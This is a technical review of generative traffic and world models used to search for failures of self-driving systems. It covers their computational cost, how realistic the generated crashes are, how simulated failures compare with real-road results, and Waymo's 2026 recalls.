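The time this takes depends on the network. *Flow-ERD* (Hwang, Om and colleagues, 2026) presents a traffic model with only 7 million parameters that uses 16 passes per planning cycle. It generates eight seconds of traffic in 2.09 seconds on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, the 10,000 scenarios would take 14.5 hours on a single processor, without any steering towards collisions.

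### From noise to actions in one pass

*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) reduces sampling to one step. Its model generates accelerations and yaw rates for the next 5.2 seconds, and equations of vehicle motion turn these into paths.

In training, the program mixes a recorded sequence of actions a with random noise ε:

z = (1 − t) · ε + t · a.

At t = 0, z is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded actions. An ordinary flow model learns the velocity v at which z should move at each value of t, then follows it from noise to actions in many small steps. A single large step would not work because the noise at t = 0 contains no information about which actions it should become, so the best estimate of v points to the average of all the recorded ones. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average of their paths runs into it.

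RiskFlow therefore uses MeanFlow, an existing method that learns the average velocity u between t and a later point r. Multiplying u by r − t gives the whole distance that z travels between them. From t = 0 to r = 1, this is the full distance from noise to actions, so

a = ε + u,

and the network has to run only once. If the noise is −0.7 and u is 0.9, for example, the action is 0.2.

There are no recorded average velocities to train on, but u and v are related by

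v = u − (r − t) · du/dt.

The training data provide a target for v, namely a − ε, and training adjusts u until the right-hand side matches it.

Li and colleagues limit du/dt to between −0.03 and 0.03, which may undo much of the benefit. With this limit, u can differ from v by at most 0.03, while recorded actions probably have a standard deviation of about 1 in the same units. In theory, a fully trained model would then generate almost the average action whatever the noise, which is the problem the average velocity is meant to solve. Li and colleagues do not measure how much the model's outputs vary, so it is unclear how far this happens in practice.

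### Guidance without further passes

In guided diffusion, the program pushes a half-finished trajectory and the network then has to run again to continue from it. RiskFlow's guidance changes the finished actions instead. In each planning cycle:

1. The network runs once and produces actions for all vehicles.
2. The motion equations turn the actions into paths.
3. The program adds up the distances between each attacking car and the nearest car that is not attacking, and adds a penalty for leaving the road.
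4. It calculates how this total depends on the attackers' actions, and changes them slightly to reduce it.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 thirty times, and the simulator carries out the first half second of the result.

The calculation in step 4 goes back through the motion equations but not the network, so the thirty updates need no further network passes. The illustrative campaign includes 12 million of these updates in total.

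The drawback is that the network never processes the changed actions, so unlike in guided diffusion, it can't turn a small push to the right into a complete lane change. In RiskFlow, the motion equations keep the path physically possible and the map penalty discourages driving off the road, but neither makes the manoeuvre typical of human drivers. The updates are also so small that, with the published settings, thirty of them can change an action by only about 0.03 in the model's units.

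### RiskFlow against diffusion models

Li and colleagues compared RiskFlow with three diffusion systems on 100 nuScenes scenes, with five attacking cars in each. All four systems ran on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, with thirty guidance updates per cycle. The paper gives the other systems' collision rates only as scaled scores, so the percentages here are converted from those scores.

| Method | Scenes with a collision | Realism score (higher is better) | Time per scene |
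|---|---|---|---|
| CTG++ | 44% | 0.62 | 18.2 minutes |
| CCDiff | 46% | 0.54 | 3.8 minutes |
| CTG | 42% | 0.64 | 1.7 minutes |
| RiskFlow | 46% | 0.74 | 48.6 seconds |

RiskFlow was 2 to 22 times as fast as the others. For 10,000 scenes like these, one card would take 5.6 days with RiskFlow, 11.5 days with CTG and 126 days with CTG++.

RiskFlow uses a hundredth as many network passes as CTG but still takes about half as long. If a pass takes the same time in both systems and everything else is equal, CTG's 99 extra passes per cycle account for the difference of about 51 seconds per scene. RiskFlow's passes would then take about half a second of its 48.6 seconds per scene. Nearly all the remaining time would go on guidance, motion equations and the simulator, so an even faster network would hardly help.

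The realism score gives equal weight to four measures: time off the road, average distance from the recorded paths, final distance from them, and how far accelerations and jerk differ from human driving. Half of the score therefore rewards staying close to the recording, which a model of average driving does well. But RiskFlow also did better on the other two measures than a version in which Li and colleagues replaced only the generator with a diffusion model. With the same guidance, both versions had collisions in 46 percent of scenes. RiskFlow's vehicles spent 0.89 percent of the time off the road, compared with 1.02 percent for the diffusion version, and their accelerations and jerk differed from human driving by 7.7, compared with 11.1.

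The collision results are much less convincing. Without guidance, RiskFlow's network already produced a collision in 49 percent of scenes, and the diffusion version in 48 percent. The map penalty lowered RiskFlow's rate to 44 percent, and adding the attack raised it to 46 percent, so most of the collisions probably come from errors in the traffic model. Li and colleagues also count collisions between any two vehicles, even if the ego vehicle isn't involved. RiskFlow is clearly faster, but these experiments don't show that it finds failures of a driving system faster.

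Replanning less often also reduces the number of model passes, but RiskFlow's realism score fell from 0.74 to 0.54 when it replanned every five seconds instead of every second. The traffic can't react to the ego vehicle between plans.

### Reusing half-finished plans

A simulator that makes a new plan ten times a second uses only the first tenth of a second of each one. *SceneDiffuser* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a traffic model from Waymo, reuses the rest. It stores a plan in which the next moment is almost free of noise and later moments are increasingly noisy. At each simulation step, a single pass removes a little noise from the whole plan. The simulator then carries out the moment that is now clean, and the others move up one place.

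Simulating eight seconds of traffic took 96 passes: 16 to set up the first plan and one for each of the 80 steps. Starting again at every step would have taken 1,280 passes (16 × 80). The realism score also rose from 0.49 to 0.67, because successive plans that started from fresh noise were inconsistent with each other and the errors accumulated. According to Jiang and colleagues, another team had found replanning even once a second computationally infeasible on the full set of test scenarios. Flow-ERD now replans twice a second and still runs almost four times faster than real time.

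In *SceneDiffuser++*, Tan, Lambert and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to whole trips, during which road users appear and disappear. They point out that the original model generated the ego vehicle together with the traffic, so the two might have cooperated. The original model's realism score is therefore weak evidence of how the traffic would react to an independent driving system.

Liu, Niedoba and colleagues (2025) tested this for a similar method in *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation*. They slowed one recorded car so it covered only half its original path, and let the model control everyone else for four seconds.

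| Planning method | Time per run | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, never updated | 4 seconds | 5.2% |
| New one-second plan at every step | 41 seconds | 1.4% |
| Reused plan, half a second ahead | 20 seconds | 1.9% |
| Reused plan, one second ahead | 12 seconds | 2.4% |

A half-finished plan already contains an assumption about what the slow car will do, and the model can't fully correct it in the few passes that remain. The extra collisions are therefore false failures, like the rear-end crashes that happen when simulated traffic replays a recording. Across 10,000 such runs, reusing the one-second plan would save about 82 hours of computing but add about 100 collisions for engineers to examine.

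### Training costs and running costs

Developers train a generative model once, but using it to generate output takes computation in every run. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) generates starting scenes, which consist of lanes and the positions of road users. It reduces the computation for both training and generation by using a latent space with one short list of numbers for each lane and each road user. SLEDGE, an earlier system, also generates scenes in a latent space, but it first draws each scene as an image, so its model has to process many empty pixels.

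The smaller version of Scenario Dreamer generates a scene in 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.67 for the largest version of SLEDGE. It took 96 GPU hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to train, compared with 960 for SLEDGE. Its scenes were also more realistic, with vehicles overlapping in 11.9 percent of cases instead of 21.2 percent. The smaller model saves 864 GPU hours in training but only 1.6 hours in generating 10,000 scenes. A tester would have to generate more than five million scenes before the faster generation saved more time than the training did.

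Distillation trains a fast network to imitate a slow one, which requires extra training but reduces the computation in each run. In the repainting study by Baresi and colleagues, the distilled networks took 12 milliseconds per image, while the diffusion models took one to two seconds. A test run took 15.7 minutes without repainting, 16.0 minutes with a distilled network and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. The distilled network added only 2 percent to the run time partly because the simulator was slow, at 471 milliseconds per step. In the CARLA simulator, with three larger images per step, repainting added 20 percent.

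Each distilled network took about four GPU hours to train, plus over an hour to generate its 2,000 training images with the slowest diffusion method. It then saved almost an hour per run, so it would take about six runs to make up the time spent preparing it. The study used each network for only four runs, so the main benefit there was probably that consecutive images matched.

The driving system also takes computing time. One of the small lane-keeping networks in the repainting study needed only 1.2 of the 471 milliseconds per step, but a commercial system that processes many cameras may keep a car's computer fully busy. If it can't run faster than real time, 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds take about 56 hours on one such computer, however fast the generator is.

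### Camera images in real time

World models have recently become fast enough for closed-loop tests. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reports speeds for a version of its model that uses only two denoising steps and generates images of 1,280 by 704 pixels. One GB300, a recent NVIDIA data-centre processor, generates a single camera view in real time, at 30 frames per second. The multi-camera version needs several processors, and 16 of them generate 105 frames per second for each camera. At this speed, the 16 processors would take about 16 hours (254 GPU hours) to generate images for 10,000 scenarios of 20 seconds each.

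A large developer can easily afford that. But random search would take about 29,000 GPU years to find 100 failures of a driving system that fails once in 100 million runs, so testers still have to steer the search.

*CausalDrive* (2026) describes another driving world model that uses fewer than four steps and generates more than 12 frames per second. Waymo says that a more efficient variant of its world model can simulate longer scenes with much less computing, but gives no figures. NVIDIA's software has also sped up two other video models, running them up to 1.95 and 2.49 times as fast as their official code did.

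### Whether faster models lose rare behaviour

A fast model is of little use to a tester if it no longer generates rare behaviour. Some distillation methods make this likely because they minimise the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of

log( p_model / p_data )

over the samples that the model generates. Suppose 99 percent of drivers go straight on at a junction and 1 percent make a U-turn. If the model always goes straight on, the divergence is log(1 / 0.99), or about 0.01, so losing every U-turn costs almost nothing. For behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 cases, the penalty is 0.0001, and small errors in ordinary driving easily outweigh it.

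Hwang and colleagues measured this effect when they fine-tuned their traffic model with such an objective. Their measure of variety, based on how far apart the road users are in different runs of the same scene, fell from 0.186 to 0.168. Adding a term that rewards variety brought it back to 0.183, and in one example, rare U-turns reappeared. The term steers the model toward a slightly flattened distribution, so its frequencies no longer quite match those of recorded traffic. A tester estimating failure rates would have to correct for this.

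Their fine-tuning kept all 16 sampling steps, so it shows the effect of the objective, not of fewer steps. But *CausalDrive* uses a related objective to reduce the number of steps. It also warns that directly distilling a model that processes a whole video at once into one that generates it piece by piece can collapse several valid futures into one blurred prediction.

Hwang and colleagues ran each scene 64 times to check which manoeuvres the model still produced. A manoeuvre with a probability of 1 percent is missing from 64 runs about half the time, so this check can't detect the loss of one that happens once in 10,000 runs. To be fairly sure of seeing such a rare manoeuvre, a developer would need to run the same scene 30,000 times. That would take 17 hours at Flow-ERD's speed, which is practical for a few important scenes.

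Speed can make up for some loss of variety. If one model is ten times as fast as another and generates a dangerous manoeuvre in a fifth as many runs, a tester still sees the manoeuvre twice as often per hour. But if the faster model never generates the manoeuvre, more runs don't help.

### Motions first, images later

Traffic is much cheaper to generate than camera images, so a tester can search among motions first and generate images only for the most promising scenarios. Let c₁ be the cost of a run with motions alone, c₂ the cost of a run with images, f the share of scenarios that get images, and r the share of all failures found in those scenarios. The two-stage search costs c₁ + f · c₂ per scenario instead of c₂, and finds a share r of the failures. It therefore finds more failures for the same cost if

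r > f + c₁/c₂.

A 20-second scenario takes about 5.2 GPU seconds with Flow-ERD and 91 with the multi-camera version of OmniDreams, so c₁/c₂ is about 0.06. OmniDreams, which generates the images, runs on a more expensive processor, so the ratio in money is probably lower. If the tester generates images for 5 percent of the scenarios, the first stage is worthwhile when those scenarios contain more than 11 percent of the failures.

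Planning failures are easy to detect by simulating motions alone. If the driving system brakes too late when a car cuts in, a motion-only run already shows a near miss. Testing 10,000 scenarios this way would take about 27 GPU hours instead of 254. Before generating any images, the tester can also check whether each crash was avoidable, because that check needs only positions and a map.

The first stage doesn't help find perception failures, such as missing the pedestrian in the dinosaur costume. Such a scenario looks harmless when only motions are simulated, so it is no more likely than any other to be among the 5 percent. To find these failures, a tester should generate sensor data from the start and choose scenes where something is hard to detect.

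A tester who doesn't know which kind of failure to expect can also generate images for a random sample of the rejected scenarios. If none of 1,000 sampled scenarios produces a failure, the failure rate among all the rejected ones is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. This check takes about 25 GPU hours, almost as many as the two-stage search.

For an end-to-end driving system, the tester has to substitute a simpler planner in the first stage, and scenarios that are difficult for that planner may be easy for the real system.

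## Whether generated failures match real dangers

A more efficient search helps only if the failures it finds could happen on real roads. Researchers can check this in three ways. They can compare generated crashes with records of real ones, or run a real car through a test that it failed in simulation. When a self-driving car fails on the road, investigators can also look up whether generated tests had already produced that failure. This last check would be the most direct, but it has the least public evidence.

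### Crash statistics at a Michigan roundabout

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) compares simulated and real crashes at a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which had the fourth-highest crash rate in the state. The real data came from roadside sensors that recorded traffic and from police reports of crashes between 2016 and 2020. In about 15,000 hours of simulated traffic, cars in the NeuralNDE simulator crashed 1.25 times per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 times in reality. The simulated crashes also had nearly the same mix of types, such as sideswipes and rear-end collisions, and a similar range of severity.

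The simulated crash rate and mix of crashes are very close to the real ones, but largely because Yan and colleagues tuned them to match. In each time step, a neural network trained on recorded traffic proposes where every vehicle will go next. If the proposal contains a crash, the simulator either lets it happen, with a certain probability, or uses another network to move the cars apart. This correction reduces errors in measures such as the crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

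Yan and colleagues set the probability of accepting a crash in two steps. They begin with one probability for all types of crash and repeatedly apply

new probability = old probability × real crash rate / simulated crash rate.

Once the overall rate is right, they adjust each type separately:

probability for a type = common probability × real share of that type / simulated share of that type.

Suppose rear-end collisions make up 40 percent of simulated crashes but only 20 percent of real ones. The adjustment halves the probability of accepting a simulated rear-end collision. With this adjustment, any traffic model that produces every type of crash at least occasionally could match the real crash rate and mix of crash types, even if its cars crashed for unrealistic reasons.

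Severity and near misses are better evidence, because the formulas do not fit them directly. Yan and colleagues measured the time between one car leaving a small patch of road and another entering it, and the simulated times were distributed much like the real ones. However, the real times came from the same roundabout as the training data. A harder test would be to tune the simulator on one roundabout and then predict the crashes at another. Yan and colleagues also built a model of a German roundabout, but checked only its normal driving.

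Police reports are also an imperfect standard because they leave out minor bumps that nobody reports, while the simulator counts every overlap between two cars' outlines as a crash.

More importantly, these records describe how human drivers crash, while a tester wants to know how a self-driving car crashes. Yan and colleagues point out that people may drive differently around self-driving cars. A self-driving car can also make mistakes that no human would. For example, it might brake hard because it mistakes a cyclist painted on the back of a van for a real one, and the car behind may then hit it. Human crash records include plenty of rear-end collisions but do not show how often a collision with this cause would happen.

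### Generators that learn from recorded crashes

Some newer methods use crash data to choose what the attacking car does. *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with roughly 1,000 surveillance videos of road accidents and discarded those with poor images, unavoidable collisions or too little footage of the lead-up. It then used image-recognition software to estimate the paths of 385 road users in the remaining 144 or so crashes. The crashes are real, but the paths are approximate and the selection is not a representative sample.

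RCG measures similarity in an embedding of driving behaviour. The neural network that creates it first learns from ordinary driving logs. A program labels each driver's behaviour there as safe, neutral or unsafe according to

d = danger of what the driver did − danger if the driver had simply carried on.

Behaviour is unsafe if d is well above zero. The crash videos, which people labelled by hand, then refine the embedding.

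To choose an attack, the program takes 32 possible paths for the other car and keeps the six that come closest to the ego vehicle's earlier paths. It then picks the path with the smallest average distance to its 8 or 15 nearest unsafe examples in the embedding. This distance measures how closely a path resembles dangerous behaviour in general, not any particular crash. The unsafe examples appear to come from the ordinary logs, so the recorded crashes affect the choice only through their effect on the embedding.

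Stoler and colleagues added this selection step to two earlier methods, CAT and SEAL. In SEAL, the attacker can react to the ego vehicle during the run. They then trained a simulated driver on the scenarios from each method and tested it on seven sets of scenarios. The table shows the averages.

| Training scenarios | Driver succeeds | Driver leaves the road | Driver crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 36.8% | 34.7% | 28.5% |
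| CAT with RCG | 40.4% | 31.0% | 28.6% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 28.9% | 31.3% |
| SEAL with RCG | 42.8% | 26.5% | 30.7% |

Stoler and colleagues report that success improved by an average of 9.2 percent, which amounts to three or four percentage points. Nearly all of the improvement came from the driver leaving the road less often. When they trained the embedding without the crash videos, the success rate with SEAL fell from 42.8 to 38.4 percent, but the crash rate stayed at 30.7 percent. The videos therefore seem to make the scenarios more useful for training, though not for teaching a driver to avoid collisions.

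If a self-driving system drives better after training on generated crashes, that is also only indirect evidence that the crashes are realistic. Stoler and colleagues do report that the impacts became more glancing, like those in videos where drivers softened a collision. But they selected those videos to highlight subtle and reactive behaviour, so the comparison does not cover crashes in general.

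*KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses categories of crashes instead of individual crashes. Its knowledge base draws on real pre-crash data, driving statistics, traffic rules and a classification of pre-crash situations from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. Each entry links a type of collision to a road situation, the positions of the vehicles and a trigger, such as hard braking or a late merge.

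A language model trained on this material picks the type of collision that suits a scene, along with one attacker and up to two support vehicles, which hem in the ego vehicle without touching it. The similarity score measures how well a scene matches a category in road layout, positions, movements and timing. A generated rear-end crash can therefore fit its category perfectly and still happen at a speed or distance that is rare in real ones.

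The main improvement is that the cause of each crash is clearer. Without the language model and its accompanying rules, 43.6 percent of scenarios contained multiple collisions. The complete system produced no such scenarios, mostly because one rule forbids support vehicles from hitting the ego vehicle. Its attacks caused a crash about as often (92.6 percent, compared with 93.0 percent without the language model and rules). Real crashes can involve several collisions, so excluding such cases makes failures easier to analyse but the mix of crashes less realistic.

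The 92.6 percent rate also applies to an ego vehicle that follows a fixed path. Against a learned driver that could react, the attacks succeeded in 39.0 percent of scenarios.

### Why normal driving cannot validate a crash

Although both methods use crash data to generate scenarios, they score realism mainly against ordinary driving. One common measure is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one distribution have to move to turn it into another. For simplicity, take a log of eight seconds in which the acceleration is always zero. A driver who brakes at 8 metres per second squared for one of the eight seconds gets a distance of

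(1/8) × 8 = 1 metre per second squared.

Under this measure, a driver who continues at constant speed into the back of a stationary lorry gets a distance of zero, which is a perfect score, so a driver who reacts as most people would scores worse.

Such reactions are a normal part of real crashes. Among the 385 road users in the RCG data, annotators recorded 142 cases of braking and 86 of swerving that reduced the danger. Stoler and colleagues did not penalise attackers for leaving the road, because vehicles often do so in real crashes. Many generators do penalise it, which would rule out some realistic crashes.

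Comparing a generated failure with normal logs is useful for the seconds before the danger begins. It can show, for example, whether the attacker approached the junction at a plausible speed. After that, a perfect match with the logs would be suspicious, because they record ordinary driving.

The right standard is a set of recorded crashes that played no part in building the generator, with the speeds, angles and movements before impact. It needs to be fairly large. To estimate the share of a crash type that makes up 10 percent of all crashes to within 3 percentage points, a researcher needs

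0.1 × 0.9 × (1.96 / 0.03)² ≈ 384 crashes,

which is more than twice as many as RCG has. They would also have to be a representative sample.

### The same tests on a small car

Even a crash that closely resembles a real one may depend on a flaw in the simulator. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real tests. It distinguishes false alarms, which are failures that do not recur in reality, from false confidence, which arises when a simulator misses a failure that the real system has. Only 61 of the studies combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy and safety outcomes. The researchers also warn that greater realism does not by itself show that a simulation gives the same verdicts as a physical test.

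Deliberately crashing full-size cars is dangerous and expensive, so much of the evidence comes from small ones. In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) drove a one-sixteenth-scale car around an 11-metre indoor track and repeated each test in a digital copy. Across 285 pairs of tests, they used three lane-keeping networks and disturbed the camera images with effects such as blur, fog and noise.

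The outcome was equally severe in simulation and on the real car in 58 percent of the pairs, worse on the real car in 27 percent, and worse in simulation in 15 percent. The overall failure rates were similar, at 69 percent in simulation and 72 percent on the real car. Overall rates can therefore be similar even when many individual tests have different outcomes.

By contrast, simulation sometimes overstated the effect of adversarial images, which contain a faint pattern calculated to make the network steer wrongly. The result was equally severe in simulation and reality in 56 percent of 36 pairs, and worse in simulation in the other 44 percent. Stocco and colleagues think simulated images are easier to attack because they are cleaner and more predictable than real ones. A search that optimises the attack inside a simulator may therefore produce many false alarms.

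Stocco and colleagues also looked at 86 tests that the car had passed in simulation. On the real track, it failed 25 of them, or 29 percent. The network's uncertainty in simulation helped predict which ones. Repeating only the 42 tests with the highest uncertainty on the track would have revealed 21 of the 25 failures and saved about 13 hours of physical testing.

However, the real and simulated cars used separate networks, each trained on images from that car's track. Some of the differences may therefore come from the networks, not the simulator.

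Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, avoided this problem by running the same software in simulation and in the real world. They tested one system that steers directly from camera images and one that detects obstacles with lidar and then plans a path. They also tried two combinations of simulated and real testing. In one, a real car drove while its software received simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, the car used its real sensors and a program inserted virtual objects into the sensor data. The table shows the number of failed runs.

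| System and course | Real car | Plain simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, hard course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, hard course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
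| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 |

Plain simulation matched the real car only on the three courses where nothing went wrong. It produced five failures that did not occur in reality and missed all seven that did. The sample is very small, with repeated runs of only a few situations, but it gives no evidence that plain simulation can predict real failures.

Perception caused most of the problems. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the lidar system the exact positions of the obstacles on the hard course, it did not fail in any of eight real runs or eight simulated ones. The real and simulated paths also became much more alike, although the simulated car could turn left in a far tighter circle than the real one.

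This supports what engineers from several companies said in interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of driving tests. They said that whether a simulator is good enough depends on the purpose of the test, and that one adequate for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception. A generated cut-in that makes a planner brake too late is therefore more likely to recur on the road than a generated dust storm that hides a car.

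Mixed reality matched the number of failures on every course. It is a promising way to confirm generated failures, because a real car can meet a virtual pedestrian on a closed track without hurting anyone. But the tests used a toy-sized car indoors, and the virtual objects can still look wrong.

### What an agreement rate hides

When failures are rare, a simulator can match real test results almost all the time and still be useless for finding failures. If a car fails 10 of 10,000 real tests, a simulator that never predicts a failure matches 99.9 percent of the results but misses all 10 failures.

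*SimFusion* (2026) reports a similar result for two simulators, which gave the same verdict on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware, and on 62.3 percent for another, FrenetiX. Most of these shared verdicts were passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of all scenarios. So when at least one simulator reported a failure, both did only about 4 to 7 percent of the time. The less detailed simulator usually missed a failure that the more detailed one found, and the reverse was much less common.

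Some testers use several simulators to filter out false alarms. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes running each test in three simulators and treating a failure as valid only if it happens in all three. This removes faults peculiar to one simulator, but it can also discard many real failures. If each simulator independently reproduced two thirds of the real failures, only (2/3)³, or about 30 percent, would appear in all three. Simulators can also share a fault, such as unrealistically clean sensor data, and all give the same wrong result.

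*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) compares how a simulated robot and a physical one behave when the input to their navigation system is disturbed. Simulation predicted 67 percent of the disturbances that made the physical robot fail, but missed 28 others. The paper warns against treating a pass in simulation as proof of safety.

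A tester needs to know both the share of simulated failures that recur in reality and the share of real failures that simulation predicts, rather than a single agreement rate. Measuring the second share requires repeating some of the tests that the car passed in simulation on a test track, because repeating only the simulated failures can reveal false alarms but not the failures that simulation missed.

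### Results from full-size cars and world models

In ordinary driving, a simulated car's behavior can track a real car's quite well. *Sim2Val* (2025) used events such as bends, stops and intersections from road tests of a full-size car. It replayed the first two seconds of each event in simulation, then let the driving software control the car for the next eight. The simulated car's position in its lane and its distance from other road users correlated strongly with the real measurements.

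This correlation lets a tester use cheap simulated runs to sharpen a real measurement:

improved estimate = real average − β × (simulated average for the same events − simulated average for many more events).

If the events on the road happened to be unusually difficult, the term in brackets measures by how much, and the formula corrects for it. With the best choice of β and unlimited simulation, the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − ρ²) times its original value, where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results. If ρ² is 0.5, simulation reduces the variance as much as doubling the number of road tests would.

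The method is much less helpful for very rare failures, because a tester has to observe some real failures to estimate how well simulated failures predict them. If the road tests contain none, the tester cannot use the formula to draw conclusions about the road from simulated crashes.

Studies of world models have a similar gap. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* describes six software versions that ranked the same in generated and real driving, but a ranking compares only totals. If one version brakes late 10 times in each setting and another 20 times, the totals match even if the late braking happens in completely different situations in generated and real driving.

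In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a video world model to test a planner they were adapting to a new vehicle. Conventional further training raised the planner's score on recorded data from 0.698 to 0.809, but its collision rate when driving in the world model rose from 4.4 to 12.2 percent. The score measured each planned path as a whole, while the car follows only the first part before planning again, so a small speed error at the start of every plan added up.

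This is a good example of closed-loop simulation exposing a fault that did not show up in recordings. Zhu and colleagues explain the cause, which makes the fault more believable than a collision count alone would. But the collisions happened only in generated video, so the 12.2 percent rate does not show how often a real car would have crashed.

### A flooded road and two closed freeways

The remaining check starts with failures on real roads. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be impossible to drive through, slowed down, and kept driving. Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles with the affected software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which contains Waymo's account, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on higher-speed roads, but the field for the cause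 is blank.

On the same day, Waymo began using weather rules and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a high risk of flooding. It was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the report on May 6.

In February, Waymo had shown a flooded street with floating furniture among the scenes from its world model. Public documents do not say whether Waymo ran generated tests on this behaviour, so the case is not evidence for or against the method. Its engineers may never have tested a flood on a fast road. They may have tested one and seen the car stop because the simulated water differed from real water. Or they may have found the fault and still been working on it when the car reached the flood.

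According to the filing, the car detected the water, so it would have passed a test of perception alone. A score based on collisions could also have missed the fault, since there may be nothing in a flood to hit. A suitable test would have had to require the car to stop before water it cannot cross, and to cover roads with different speed limits, because the same software might have passed on a slow residential street.

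In June and November 2026, Waymo issued further recalls after its cars entered closed work zones on freeways. These would make a better test of generated scenarios than the flood. After the June recall, engineers had a real failure to start from, and a generator could have varied the cones, barriers, signs, lighting and traffic around it. With a record of which variations Waymo ran between June and November, and how the car behaved in them, outsiders could judge whether generating scenarios from a known failure helps find related ones. The November recall alone is not enough to judge this, because the later failure may have had a different cause.

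### Why a good safety record does not isolate simulation

Waymo's safety record is much better than one would expect from a list of recalls. The estimated 95 percent reduction in serious crashes compared with human drivers is based on only about three crashes. Accounting for chance alone, the reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent, which is still strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers where they operate.

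Waymo's safety record is not evidence that generated tests made its cars safer, because Waymo also has good sensors, detailed maps, years of road testing and control over where its cars drive. For example, the temporary remedy for flooding reduces the risk without changing how the car handles water. Isolating the effect of generated tests would require comparing two fleets that differ only in whether their developers used them.

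Even that comparison would take billions of miles of driving. Suppose generated tests halve the rate of serious crashes, and the fleet without them has Waymo's current rate of about three per 270 million miles. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each fleet would have to drive roughly 4 billion miles, enough to expect about 46 serious crashes in the fleet without generated tests. Counting minor crashes would be quicker, but generated tests may affect them differently.

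### The faults that nobody hears about

Companies must report safety defects in cars already on the road, but they rarely publish faults they caught in simulation and fixed before release. Outsiders therefore see mostly the failures that testing missed.

Outsiders can't tell from recall counts alone how many serious faults generated tests caught. Suppose one developer's software has 100 such faults, and the developer finds and fixes 95 of them using generated tests. Another developer's software has only five, and its generated tests find none. Both release cars with five faults and might have the same number of recalls.

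Companies' publications about their own simulators have the opposite bias. They show impressive scenes and favourable comparisons, and companies have little reason to publish false alarms. For example, without road-test figures for *X-World 1.6*, readers cannot judge the size of the improvement that testers noticed, or tell whether some kinds of driving got worse.

If engineers fix a fault before releasing the software, the failure never happens on the road. They then can't tell from road data whether it would have injured someone or existed only in the simulator.

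### A record that would allow a judgement

Outsiders could judge the method if developers kept a dated register of generated tests and gave an independent body a copy before each software release. For every failure, the register would need to contain:

- the software version, the scenario and the safety requirement that the car broke;
- an estimate of how often the situation occurs, and whether a competent driver could have avoided the crash;
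- the engineers' decision to fix the fault, accept the risk or blame the simulator, with the reason;
- whether tests from driving logs or human experts had also found it.

It would also have to list the situations in which the car passed, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a test had missed a fault or had never been run.

After a year, the independent body would compare the register with failures on the road. If the register already contained 12 of 20 road failures, generated tests would have found 60 percent of them beforehand, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 36 to 81 percent. If conventional tests had also found 10 of those 12, generated tests would have added only two.

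This share alone would be too pessimistic, because the 20 would not include the faults that engineers fixed. The independent body could therefore install the old software in a car and repeat a random sample of the fixed failures on a closed track, with dummies or virtual road users in place of people. It should also repeat some of the tests that the car had passed. The results would give the shares of false alarms and missed failures for a full-size car running the software that would have driven people.

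The entries would have to be specific, because a developer could claim that "flooded road" predicted almost any incident involving water. The April 20 incident could have confirmed a more precise entry, such as "drives into water of unknown depth at reduced speed on a road with a 40 mile per hour limit".
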